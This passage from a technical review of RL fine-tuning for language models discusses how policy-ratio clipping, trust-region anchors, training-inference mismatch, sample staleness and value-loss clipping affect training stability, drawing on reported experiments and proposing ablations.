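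The first question was whether training needs a trust region at the learning rates usual for language models, around 10⁻⁶. The plain policy gradient weighted by the ratio had no trust region, and neither did CISPO, which capped the weight at 3. With both methods, the difference between the two programs' probabilities grew during training until performance collapsed, sooner with CISPO. DPPO kept the difference small and came close to a perfect score.

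Qi and colleagues then looked for the weakest limit that would prevent the collapse. They started from the uncapped policy gradient and dropped a token only if its response had a negative advantage and

q − p_now ≥ 0.5

Removing these tokens prevented the collapse and kept training stable, although they accounted for at most 0.5 per cent of updates. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose. Because the collapse stopped when the tokens were removed, this is stronger evidence that they contributed to it than a correlation with falling rewards would be.

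Qi and colleagues suggest that heavily penalizing a high-probability token damages what the model has learned. But the 0.5 fall in probability that the rule requires can come from mismatch between the generator and the training software instead of from training. A token that had 0.6 in the generator and 0.05 in the training software meets the condition before the first update, and the worst tokens in *LongCat-Next* came close to this pattern. When Qi and colleagues measured the fall from the recomputed probability, which leaves out the mismatch, the same threshold no longer prevented the collapse, so mismatch probably accounted for much of the gap on the harmful tokens.

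The choice of anchor made the same difference to complete methods. MiniRL, a version of PPO that clips the ratio to the recomputed probability, collapsed. So did DPPO with the KL limit after Qi and colleagues switched its anchor from the recorded to the recomputed probability. Nothing else changed in that test, so it is the cleanest comparison of the two anchors. Qi and colleagues conclude that a trust region must start from the policy that generated the samples. Skipping the recomputation also saves about 25 per cent of the training compute.

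### Limits of a better anchor

DPPO worked with the recorded anchor, but ordinary ratio clipping may still fail with it. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* tested this with VeXact, a generation program that gives exactly the same token probabilities as the training software. The experiment used clipped GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B, with four updates per batch and problems from the same kind of solvability test.

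With VeXact, the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and a recomputed anchor, it fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to nearly zero after step 1,665. With vLLM and the recorded anchor, it fell to about 0.4 but not to zero. According to the paper, training remained unstable because the optimizer improves probabilities as the training software computes them, and some of those improvements disappear when the weights return to the generator.

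VeXact also makes it possible to train with no gap. In runs that made one unclipped update per batch and differed only in the generation program, Qwen3-30B-A3B reached a training reward of 0.753 with VeXact, while with vLLM its reward peaked at 0.574 and then fell to 0.255. These results support Ahmadian and colleagues' view that a language model can train without a clip, at least when the samples are truly fresh.

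Marek and Ryabinin offer a reason why clipping copes badly with mismatch. Let s be the gradient of the sampled token's log-probability. At any point in a response, the average update over the tokens that the generator might write is

E[A · s] = E[A] · E[s] + Cov(A, s)

If both programs agree, E[s] is zero and only the covariance remains, reflecting which tokens led to better results. If they disagree, E[s] isn't zero, and the first term pulls the policy toward the generator's version of it after a promising start to a response and pushes it away after a mistake. The generator later receives the new weights, so the error feeds back into the next samples. A 2 per cent discrepancy on every token can build up this way without any ratio leaving the clip range.

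Their experiments fit this account. They trained Qwen3-0.6B on Countdown with one update per batch and computed the ratios against the recorded probabilities. Training with PPO or DAPO clipping did not collapse when the generator received new weights only every 64 updates, but it did when the generator used 8-bit numbers. DPPO also collapsed in runs with artificial noise in the generator's weights, at about step 160, 80 or 20, depending on the amount of noise.

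Li, Zhou and Lan repeated the comparison with four PPO updates per batch and an anchor recomputed at the start of each batch. They measured each model's distance from one trained on fresh samples, in multiples of the usual distance between two models trained on fresh samples, so lower is better.

| Method | 8-bit generator: distance | 8-bit generator: puzzles solved | Delayed generator: distance | Delayed generator: puzzles solved |
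|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient, one update per batch | 12.7 | 26.4% | 345 | 0.2% |
| PPO without the clip | 336 | 0.0% | 534 | 0.0% |
| PPO with the clip | 14.3 | 26.2% | 699 | 0.0% |

The model trained on fresh samples solved 46.5 per cent of problems. With the 8-bit generator, the clip undid the harm from the three extra updates but not the harm from the mismatch. With the delayed generator, the clip didn't help at all, because the anchor was recomputed for each batch, so the ratio didn't include the delay.

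Li, Zhou and Lan say their result for delay differs from Marek and Ryabinin's because of the anchor, which is plausible. Their method clips against the generator's weights, and it ended at a distance of only 1.9 and solved 31.7 per cent. But it also corrects for the mismatch and can refresh the generator early, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the anchor. Their explanation of the 8-bit failures is less convincing for Marek and Ryabinin's runs. It assumes that the anchor leaves the mismatch out of the ratio, but Marek and Ryabinin computed the ratio from recorded probabilities, which include the mismatch, and clipping still failed.

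### Reported clip fractions

If the gap explains when clipping matters, clip fractions should be higher where the clip range makes a difference. The published figures suggest they are, but researchers measured them at very different moments.

| Setting | Clip fraction | When measured |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper and HalfCheetah (Han and Sung) | 15–20% | Last pass over each batch |
| Humanoid (Han and Sung) | Over 60% | Last pass over each batch |
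| RLHF on GPT-2, OpenAI's optimizer (Huang and colleagues) | 0.46% | Start of training |
| RLHF on GPT-2, PyTorch's optimizer (Huang and colleagues) | 2.02% | Start of training |
| RLHF on Llama and Pythia (Ahmadian and colleagues) | Under 5% of the loss | Average per batch |
| Delayed generator, anchor recomputed for each batch (*Probe the Harness*) | 0% | Every update |

Clipping is most frequent in the last pass, whereas an average over the batch includes the first update, which normally can't be clipped. A robot's ratio is also the product of the ratios for all its motors. We therefore can't use the table to work out how much further a robot's policy moves than a language model's. None of these figures comes from a long mathematics run that later collapsed, where they would be most useful.

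Robot policies can have a kind of mismatch too, in which noise in the action probabilities triggers clipping without a large vocabulary. *P3* (2026) studies robot policies that pass observations through a random encoder, so the code can only estimate an action's probability. With one random draw per estimate, 35.4 per cent of samples fell outside the clip range even though the old and new policies were identical.

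### Older samples with the same clip

Several experiments vary the age of the samples while keeping the clip range fixed. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K arithmetic and split each batch of 256 responses into 32 updates, so the last update used samples that were 31 updates old. The table shows accuracy for two random seeds after 80 training steps. Training on fresh samples reached 52.6 per cent.

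| Treatment of old samples | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio clipping at 0.2 | 53.8% | 52.1% |
| GSPO, with a much narrower range | 52.3% | 53.1% |
| No ratio and no clip | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Ratio without a clip | 48.0% | 46.3% |

Clipping made the old samples as useful as fresh ones. But in Çağatan and colleagues' experiments, clipped GRPO collapsed on most models with 16 passes over each batch. Reuse may explain the difference, since 16 passes train the policy on the same rewards 16 times, while splitting a batch into 32 parts uses each response only once.

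Clipping can also make very old samples nearly useless. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a staleness setting of 1,024, which keeps the generating policy fixed through a very long series of updates. Ratio limits of 0.8 and 1.2 clipped far more tokens than they did at low staleness, and accuracy levelled off early. Limits of 0 and 5 allowed faster learning at first but later led to collapse. *GIPO* (2026) reports a similar problem when a simulated robot arm learned to open a door from old experience. PPO's clip left more samples contributing almost nothing than did methods that gradually reduce a sample's weight.

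Old samples also have old advantages, which clipping doesn't correct. *AsyncOPD* (2026) separates the effects of old samples and old advantages in distillation, where a model learns to match a teacher's probabilities on text the model itself wrote. In this setting, the training code can recompute each advantage for the current policy. With samples up to 64 updates old, clipping helped when the advantages were old but hurt when they were recomputed. Training worked best with recomputed advantages and no clipping. Ordinary RLHF can't easily recompute its advantages this way, because they come from complete responses that the old policy wrote.

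Counting updates measures a sample's age only roughly, because a larger learning rate moves the policy further with each update. In Li, Zhou and Lan's runs, halving the learning rate gave the same curves when they plotted results against the learning rate times the number of updates. They also tracked the effective sample size, which is 1 divided by the average squared ratio and falls as the ratios spread out. On Qwen3-1.7B, weighting old samples by a capped ratio began to fail at step 11, when the effective sample size fell below half the batch.

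### Why the early runs did not collapse

The number and size of the updates can't explain the whole disagreement. Unclipped training failed for Qi and colleagues, even though they took about as few steps per batch as Ahmadian and colleagues or Zheng and colleagues and used a similarly low learning rate.

Response length is probably part of the answer. Ahmadian and colleagues' responses on the HH dialogue data averaged between 16 and 47 tokens with Llama, while Qi and colleagues allowed up to about 8,000. If the two programs disagree badly on one token in 10,000, a 40-token response has a 0.4 per cent chance of containing such a token, and an 8,000-token response has a 55 per cent chance.

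A mild mismatch takes longer to destabilize training, so the length of the run matters too. Marek and Ryabinin trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base without any correction and saw no collapse in 800 steps with an 8-bit generator. When they also stored the generator's working memory in 4 bits, training collapsed within 200 steps. Zheng and colleagues stopped many of their comparison runs early, so they could have missed a slow failure. But their full PPO-max recipe ran stably for 10,000 steps, which shows that long runs don't always collapse. That recipe used a KL penalty against a reference model, as did the runs by Ahmadian and colleagues, and the penalty may have kept both stable.

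The effect of the reward type is harder to assess. The early studies used reward models, while the later ones mostly used programs that check the answer. Qi and colleagues' RLHF experiments compared two methods that both limit the updates, so they can't show whether RLHF would collapse without a limit.

Researchers also disagree about whether mismatch is a cause or a symptom of unstable training. *Beyond Precision* (2026) treats its growth as a failure of optimization, linked to noisy gradients, and reports that lowering the learning rate when responses suddenly lengthen keeps both the mismatch and training under control. The VeXact runs show that removing mismatch can prevent a collapse, but they don't rule out this explanation. A small mismatch could disturb the updates, and the disturbed policy could then produce a larger mismatch, in a cycle that stopping either step would break.

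### An experiment to separate the causes

A set of small runs could test most of these explanations by switching each source of the gap on and off:

- **Reuse:** one pass over each batch, or four.
- **Delay:** new weights for the generator after every batch, or only every 64 updates.
- **Mismatch:** VeXact, or ordinary vLLM.

This gives eight combinations. Running each with and without ratio clipping, on three random seeds, takes 48 runs per task. One task should be mathematics with an automatic checker, and the other should be RLHF with a reward model. Both should start from the same language model. These runs should compute the ratio from recorded probabilities, and a few extra runs should test the recomputed anchor.

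Delay is the easiest of the three to vary on its own. *Regularized Score Centering* (2026) varies it by keeping the generator's weights fixed for a chosen number of updates and then replacing them. The batch size and the total number of updates can stay the same, whereas extra passes over a batch always reduce the number of distinct samples per update.

Both tasks should have the same KL penalty, preferably none, and similar response lengths. The clipped and unclipped versions should each get their own learning rate, since the robot experiments showed that a shared one can mislead. Runs should last at least 2,000 steps, because one of the vLLM runs did not collapse completely until after step 1,665. The logs should record policy movement and mismatch separately, and give the clip fraction at each update, not a batch average.

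Li, Zhou and Lan have come closest to this design. They combined a delayed generator with an 8-bit one, but trained for only 40 steps on one puzzle and left PPO out of the combined condition.

If the gap fully explains when clipping matters, clipping should make no difference on either task when reuse, delay and mismatch are all off, and it should matter equally on both when the gaps are equally large. If RLHF without a clip trains successfully at a gap that makes the mathematics runs fail, the reward or the task must matter as well. If training still collapses with VeXact, one pass and no delay, stale samples can't be the cause, and no clip range will fix it.

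## Whether value-loss clipping helps a language-model critic

Differences between the generation and training software can distort the policy ratio, but they don't affect value-loss clipping, because only the training software runs the critic. The effect of value-loss clipping depends on how far the critic's predictions move during one batch and on the units of those predictions.

### What a range of 0.2 means

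According to the survey *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), the policy ratio's clip range has no units, while the critic's clip range limits the absolute change in the value estimate, in value units.

Suppose a critic predicts 80 and the actual returns are 100. With a clip range of 0.2, the loss stops decreasing once the prediction reaches 80.2, so the critic needs about 100 batches to close the gap. If the task's rewards were divided by 100, the critic would have to move from 0.8 to 1.0, which it could do in one batch.

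*T1* (2026) describes training a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model to carry out long tasks in a computer terminal. The reward is the number of automatic tests the model's work passes, divided by 20, and the policy-ratio and value-loss clip ranges are both 0.2. The critic's prediction can therefore move by the equivalent of four tests per batch before its gradient disappears. If the reward were the raw number of tests passed, the same clip range would allow a move of a fifth of a test.

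The table applies a range of 0.2 to several kinds of reward. The last column ignores overshoot and the influence of other samples.

| Reward | Possible returns | What 0.2 amounts to | Batches to cross the whole range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 for a wrong answer, 1 for a right one | 0 to 1 | 20 percentage points of success probability | 5 |
| −1 for a wrong answer, +1 for a right one | −1 to 1 | 10 percentage points of success probability | 10 |
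| Tests passed, divided by 20 | 0 to about 1.75 | 4 tests | 9 |
| Tests passed | 0 to about 35 | A fifth of a test | 175 |
| Any reward with returns up to 100 | 0 to 100 | 0.2 per cent of the range | 500 |

The limit can also be strict for some tasks in a batch and irrelevant for others. At least half of the tasks in *T1* have four tests or fewer, so their returns lie between 0 and 0.2. Once the critic's predictions for those tasks are also in that interval, no target is more than 0.2 from its prediction, so clipping has no effect. Clipping can still affect the loss on a task with 20 tests.

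Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo* includes a note that value clipping depends on the reward scaling, and the library leaves this clipping off by default. DI-engine's *Source code for ding.rl_utils.ppo* uses a single number, 0.2 by default, for both the policy-ratio and value clip ranges, so anyone who widens the ratio range also loosens the limit on the critic.

Ray, whose RLlib library has its own value-clipping setting, advises users to increase it if they expect large values. A 2024 copy of the code sets it to 10 and the policy-ratio clip to 0.3, but the two libraries' numbers aren't comparable. According to a reply in Schesch's forum thread *Ray RLLIB PPO does not solve very simple problem*, RLlib caps the loss itself at 10. If so, a prediction that is off by more than about 3.2 gets no gradient, whether it is too high or too low, whereas OpenAI's rule always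 lets the critic start moving toward its target. Schesch got PPO to work by changing the reward rather than the cap, so the thread doesn't prove that the cap was at fault.

### How reward normalization changes the limit

Many recipes divide rewards by their standard deviation, so a clip range of 0.2 allows a change of 0.2 standard deviations. If a reward model's scores have a standard deviation of 5, the limit is 1 point on the original scale, compared with 0.2 points without normalization.

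The effective limit can then change during training even if the setting stays fixed. If answers score 0 or 1 and the model gets half of them right, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the predicted chance of success can move by up to 10 percentage points per batch. When the model gets 95 per cent right, the standard deviation is about 0.22, and the prediction can move by only 4 points.

Rescaling moves the targets too. If the running estimate of the standard deviation halves, every target doubles, and the critic has to double its predictions even for prompts on which the policy behaves as before. *T1* keeps the divisor fixed at 20 because a scale that changed from batch to batch would give the critic inconsistent targets. Judging from its formula, value-loss clipping would slow the critic's adjustment to each new scale, but *T1* doesn't test this.

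### Where the critic starts

RLHF recipes usually initialize the critic as a copy of the reward model, which *OpenRLHF* (2024) lists among its techniques for stabilizing PPO. This seems like a good starting point because both networks map a text to a number.

Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that initializing the critic from the reward model can work badly for long reasoning. A reward model learns to score a response only at its final token, and it tends to give a fragment a low score because the fragment is incomplete. The critic should instead predict the score that the finished response will get. A critic copied from the reward model therefore predicts too low a score early in a response, and its predictions rise as the text goes on.

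PPO treats a rise in the critic's prediction as a sign that the last token was good, so early tokens get advantages that are too high, whatever the model wrote. In Yuan and colleagues' runs, the policy came to favour early tokens, its responses became much shorter, and its accuracy fell from the start of training.

Value-loss clipping should make this kind of start worse. If the critic's prediction for an early token is 1.0 too low and the clip range is 0.2, the critic needs at least about five batches to correct it, and the policy trains on misleading advantages in the meantime. An unclipped critic might correct it sooner if its learning rate is high enough. This is again an inference, because Yuan and colleagues did not vary value-loss clipping.

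VC-PPO fixes the problem by training the critic before the policy. It freezes the policy, collects its responses and trains the critic to predict each response's final reward. It also gives the critic and the policy different values of λ, which determines how much the advantage estimate relies on the critic's own predictions. On AIME problems, with responses limited to about 8,000 tokens, VC-PPO scored 41.9 per cent, GRPO 35.8 per cent and ordinary PPO 5.6 per cent. When the critic was pretrained but used the same λ as the policy, the score was 29.4 per cent.

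More pretraining wasn't always better. After 100 steps of policy training, 50 steps of critic pretraining gave 20.6 per cent, 100 gave 30.1 and 150 gave 25.1. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the critic overfitted at 150 steps. During pretraining, the critic's loss fell quickly at first, as its predictions reached the right general level, and then more slowly as it learned which tokens mattered. A tight value clip would prolong the first stage most.

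Value clipping should do less harm after the critic has been pretrained, because its predictions then need to change less. In *S3AC*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) pretrain the critic with plain squared error and add value-loss clipping only once the policy starts to learn. Their pretraining data come from policies of different strengths, because the starting policy alone produces too few long, correct responses. They also initialize the critic's new output layer with very small weights to keep its first predictions near zero.

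*T1* illustrates how wrong a critic can be when it isn't trained beforehand. It reports explained variance, the share of the variation in returns that the critic accounts for. A value of 1 is perfect, and a negative value means that subtracting the critic's predictions makes the advantages noisier. One critic without prior training started at −33.6 and stayed negative for 30 of 58 logged steps. With rewards of 0 or 1, a value of −33.6 means the errors could have a standard deviation of up to 2.9, almost 15 times the clip range. A critic trained beforehand, in a run with the graded test reward, settled between 0.71 and 0.86.

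Value-loss clipping could explain the slow recovery only if the critic is updated more than once per batch, because clipping can't affect the first update. Removing an error of 2.9 in steps of 0.2 would then take about 15 batches. But the pseudocode in *T1* shows only one update of each network per training step. If the real code does the same, value-loss clipping never removes a gradient, and the reported clip range of 0.2 had no effect.

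### One reward at the end of a long response

Value-loss clipping can have an effect only where the target is more than ε from the old prediction. For a language model, how often that happens depends heavily on the critic's λ.

With λ = 0.95, a common value in robot control, the final reward's weight in a token's target shrinks by 5 per cent for each token between them. At 200 tokens, the weight is about 0.00004, so the target for an early token consists almost entirely of the critic's predictions for the next few dozen tokens. If those predictions are similar, the target is close to the old prediction and clipping can't take effect, however wrong the critic is.

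With λ = 1, the target for every token is the final reward. Yuan and colleagues, Shen and colleagues, and *T1* all use this setting for the critic. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If the critic correctly predicts a 50 per cent chance of success, the target is 0.5 away from that prediction whether the answer is right or wrong, so even a perfect critic has targets outside the clip range of 0.2. Setting λ = 1, the change that made critics work for long reasoning, therefore also lets value clipping take effect more often.

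The best argument for value-loss clipping in language models is that it limits how far one unlucky response can shift the critic. An 8,000-token response with a wrong answer gives the critic 8,000 training examples, all with the target 0, but they reflect a single outcome. Suppose the critic had correctly predicted a 0.7 chance of success at the start of that response. Several passes over the batch could teach it that the prompt leads to failure. With a clip range of 0.2, value-loss clipping removes the gradient once the prediction falls to 0.5. This protection matters less in robot tasks, where a reward at every step gives the critic more varied targets.

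The argument is plausible but untested, and Yuan and colleagues' results suggest that noise isn't the critic's main problem. Their critic did better with λ = 1, which gives noisier but unbiased targets, while their policy did better with λ slightly below 1. They infer that noise harms squared-error training less than it harms policy training. If they are right, value-loss clipping is meant to reduce variability that the critic can mostly handle without it.

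A slower critic also harms the policy. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) accounts for two kinds of critic error that affect the policy's updates: how badly the network fits the returns, and how far it lags behind the changing policy. Value clipping might reduce the first error by preventing overfitting to single outcomes, but it can only increase the lag. Which effect matters more probably depends on how fast the policy is changing.

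### Small learning rates

Language-model training uses far lower learning rates than robot control, typically around 10⁻⁶ for the policy. If the critic's predictions changed as little as the policy does at this rate, value clipping would rarely take effect. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) found that ratio clipping was more effective at larger learning rates. The same should be true of value clipping, which the paper did not test.

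However, the critic's learning rate is usually higher than the policy's. *Turn-PPO* (2025), which studies agents that act over several turns, reports that it has to be about 5 to 10 times higher, or training can stagnate or diverge. Shen and colleagues use a factor of five and train the critic for two passes over each batch and the policy for one. *T1* uses a factor of 15. With more and larger steps, a critic's predictions are more likely to leave the clip range than one might expect from its learning rate, so findings that ratio clipping rarely takes effect don't carry over to value-loss clipping.

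These choices also indicate that critics tend to fail by learning too slowly, a problem that value-loss clipping could only make worse. *T1* reports that, in trial runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, raising the factor from 10 to 20 lifted the critic's explained variance from −39 to 0.11, and a factor of 30 shortened the preparation further.

The reward stayed flat across those settings, though, so a much better critic, by this measure, did not produce a better policy in those runs. Even if clipping slows the critic's learning, the effect on the final model could be small.

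### Limiting where a prediction can be

Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, restrict the critic in another way. Qi and Zhou had also worked on DPPO, and the new method, BPCO, combines it with a critic that can't predict a value outside the range of possible rewards:

V = R_min + (R_max − R_min) · ( ½ + arctan(z) / π )

Here z is the raw output of the critic's last layer, which can be any number, and R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest possible rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, a raw output of 0 gives a prediction of 0.5, an output of 1 gives 0.75 and an output of 10 gives 0.97.

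The bounded formula keeps predictions within a fixed range, while value-loss clipping limits how far the loss can move a prediction in one batch. Suppose an ordinary critic predicts 3 for a response that can score at most 1. With value clipping at 0.2, the gradient disappears once the prediction has fallen to 2.8, so it takes about ten batches to get down to 1. With the bounded formula, the critic could not predict 3.

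Qi and colleagues first tested BPCO on the 1,460 solvable mathematics problems from the DPPO stability tests, again taking four updates per batch. They changed one component at a time:

- With ordinary PPO and λ = 1, training collapsed after an initial improvement. With DPPO in its place, it was stable.
- Lowering λ to 0.99 made DPPO unstable again, because the advantages then relied more on the critic's predictions, some of which were far outside the range from 0 to 1.
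- Bounding the predictions removed those extreme values, and the training reward approached 1.
- Training the critic on the final reward, while the policy kept λ = 0.99, made learning faster and steadier.

The bound also helped when Qi and colleagues trained on a larger set of about 40,300 problems. Without it, the training reward rose more slowly and accuracy on AIME 2025 was lower. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, AIME 2025 accuracy with their baseline critic stopped improving after the first 100 steps, while BPCO reached a substantially higher accuracy. That difference can't be attributed to the bound alone, because the baseline also normalized its advantages within each batch and BPCO doesn't.

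None of these experiments tests value-loss clipping. The paper never mentions it and gives plain squared error as the critic's loss, as Yuan and colleagues do for VC-PPO. The code may differ from these formulas, since OpenAI's PPO paper left out a value clip that its code contained, and both teams built on an existing library, verl. If the formulas are accurate, the results show that a language-model critic can train well without value-loss clipping, but not that adding it would hurt.

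BPCO requires a known range of possible rewards. The range is easy to determine when a program marks answers right or wrong, but a reward model's score usually has no fixed limits. Bounding the critic's predictions is therefore least practical in ordinary RLHF as an alternative to value-loss clipping, which limits how far those predictions move.

### The missing ablation

Nobody seems to have published a language-model experiment that isolates the effect of value-loss clipping. Zheng and colleagues came closest, but they varied it together with reward and advantage normalization. Ahmadian and colleagues removed both of PPO's clips at once. The robot result, in which value clipping hurt performance at every threshold tested, has been neither confirmed nor refuted in language models.

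Recent recipes have gone both ways. The table gives the critic's loss as each source writes it.

| Recipe | Critic's loss | Rewards | Critic's preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VC-PPO | Squared error | −1 or 1 | Pretrained on final rewards |
| BPCO | Squared error, with bounded predictions | 0 or 1 in the first test | None in the first test, 15 iterations in larger runs |
| *S3AC* | Squared error in pretraining, then clipped | −1 or 1 | Pretrained on final rewards |
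| *T1* | Clipped at 0.2 | Tests passed, divided by 20 | Trained on another set of tasks |

Some recipes that clip the value loss have produced good results. Shen and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model that averaged 80.5 over seven benchmarks with their critic and 76.4 with a modern variant of GRPO. With one response per prompt, their method averaged 80.9, while the two critic-free methods they tested peaked at 70.4 and 67.4 and then declined. At 397 billion parameters, the average over five benchmarks was 87.3 with the critic and 85.1 without it. The differences were smaller on 1.5-billion-parameter models, and one critic-free method scored slightly higher in one comparison.

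These results show that large-scale training can work well with value-loss clipping. They compare a whole critic-based recipe with methods that have no critic, so they can't show whether the same critic would have done better without the clip. Shen and colleagues cite Engstrom and colleagues for the clipped loss, but that robot study didn't find a benefit from it. Shen and colleagues also report raising a different clipping threshold from 1 to 10, but that threshold limits the norm of the critic's gradient, not how far its predictions may move.

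General guides don't settle whether value-loss clipping works better than leaving it out. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that several options exist for the value loss. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* calls the value clip a stabilization detail that many implementations omit.

The missing experiment should keep the reward scale fixed, take several updates per batch so that clipping can take effect, and compare no clipping with at least two clip ranges, such as 0.2 and 0.5 for rewards of 0 or 1. The critic's learning rate should be tuned separately for each version, because an unclipped critic with a lower rate might behave like a clipped one. In half of the runs the critic should start as a copy of the reward model, and in the other half it should be pretrained. If clipping slows the correction of a bad start, it should do more harm in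 the first group.

The logs should include the critic's own clip fraction, as TRL's already do, and its explained variance against the rewards that responses actually received. Qi and colleagues found that when explained variance is measured against a target that includes the critic's own predictions, it can approach 1 while training is still unstable. Running several seeds per setting would also show whether clipping prevents occasional failures, which the robot study was poorly designed to detect.

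### Training without a critic

Value-loss clipping does not apply to critic-free methods such as GRPO and RLOO, which have no value loss. One reason to use these methods is to save memory and computation. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* notes that the critic has to be about as large as the policy, which roughly doubles both, and that it can become unstable when rewards are sparse or binary. Critic-free methods are now the more common choice for training on problems with checkable answers. Shen and colleagues describe them as widely used, and Qi and colleagues call group-based training widely adopted. *PS-PPO* (2026) reports that RLHF, too, commonly gives every token in a response the same advantage instead of using a separate value estimate for each. None of these papers gives a count, so the share of training runs that still use a critic is unknown.

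Interest in critics has grown again since 2025. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) added seven techniques to PPO in *VAPO* and report that their critic-based method outperformed both GRPO and DAPO on a 32-billion-parameter model. Group methods have to wait for the slowest response to each prompt, which slows training when responses are long, and they don't distinguish useful steps from mistakes within a response. A critic can work from a single response and give each token its own advantage.

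Researchers can return to using critics without also returning to value-loss clipping. *Start Classifying* (2026) replaces the critic's regression with classification. Such a critic doesn't train on squared error, so OpenAI's clipping rule, which takes the larger of two squared errors, would have to be redefined to apply.
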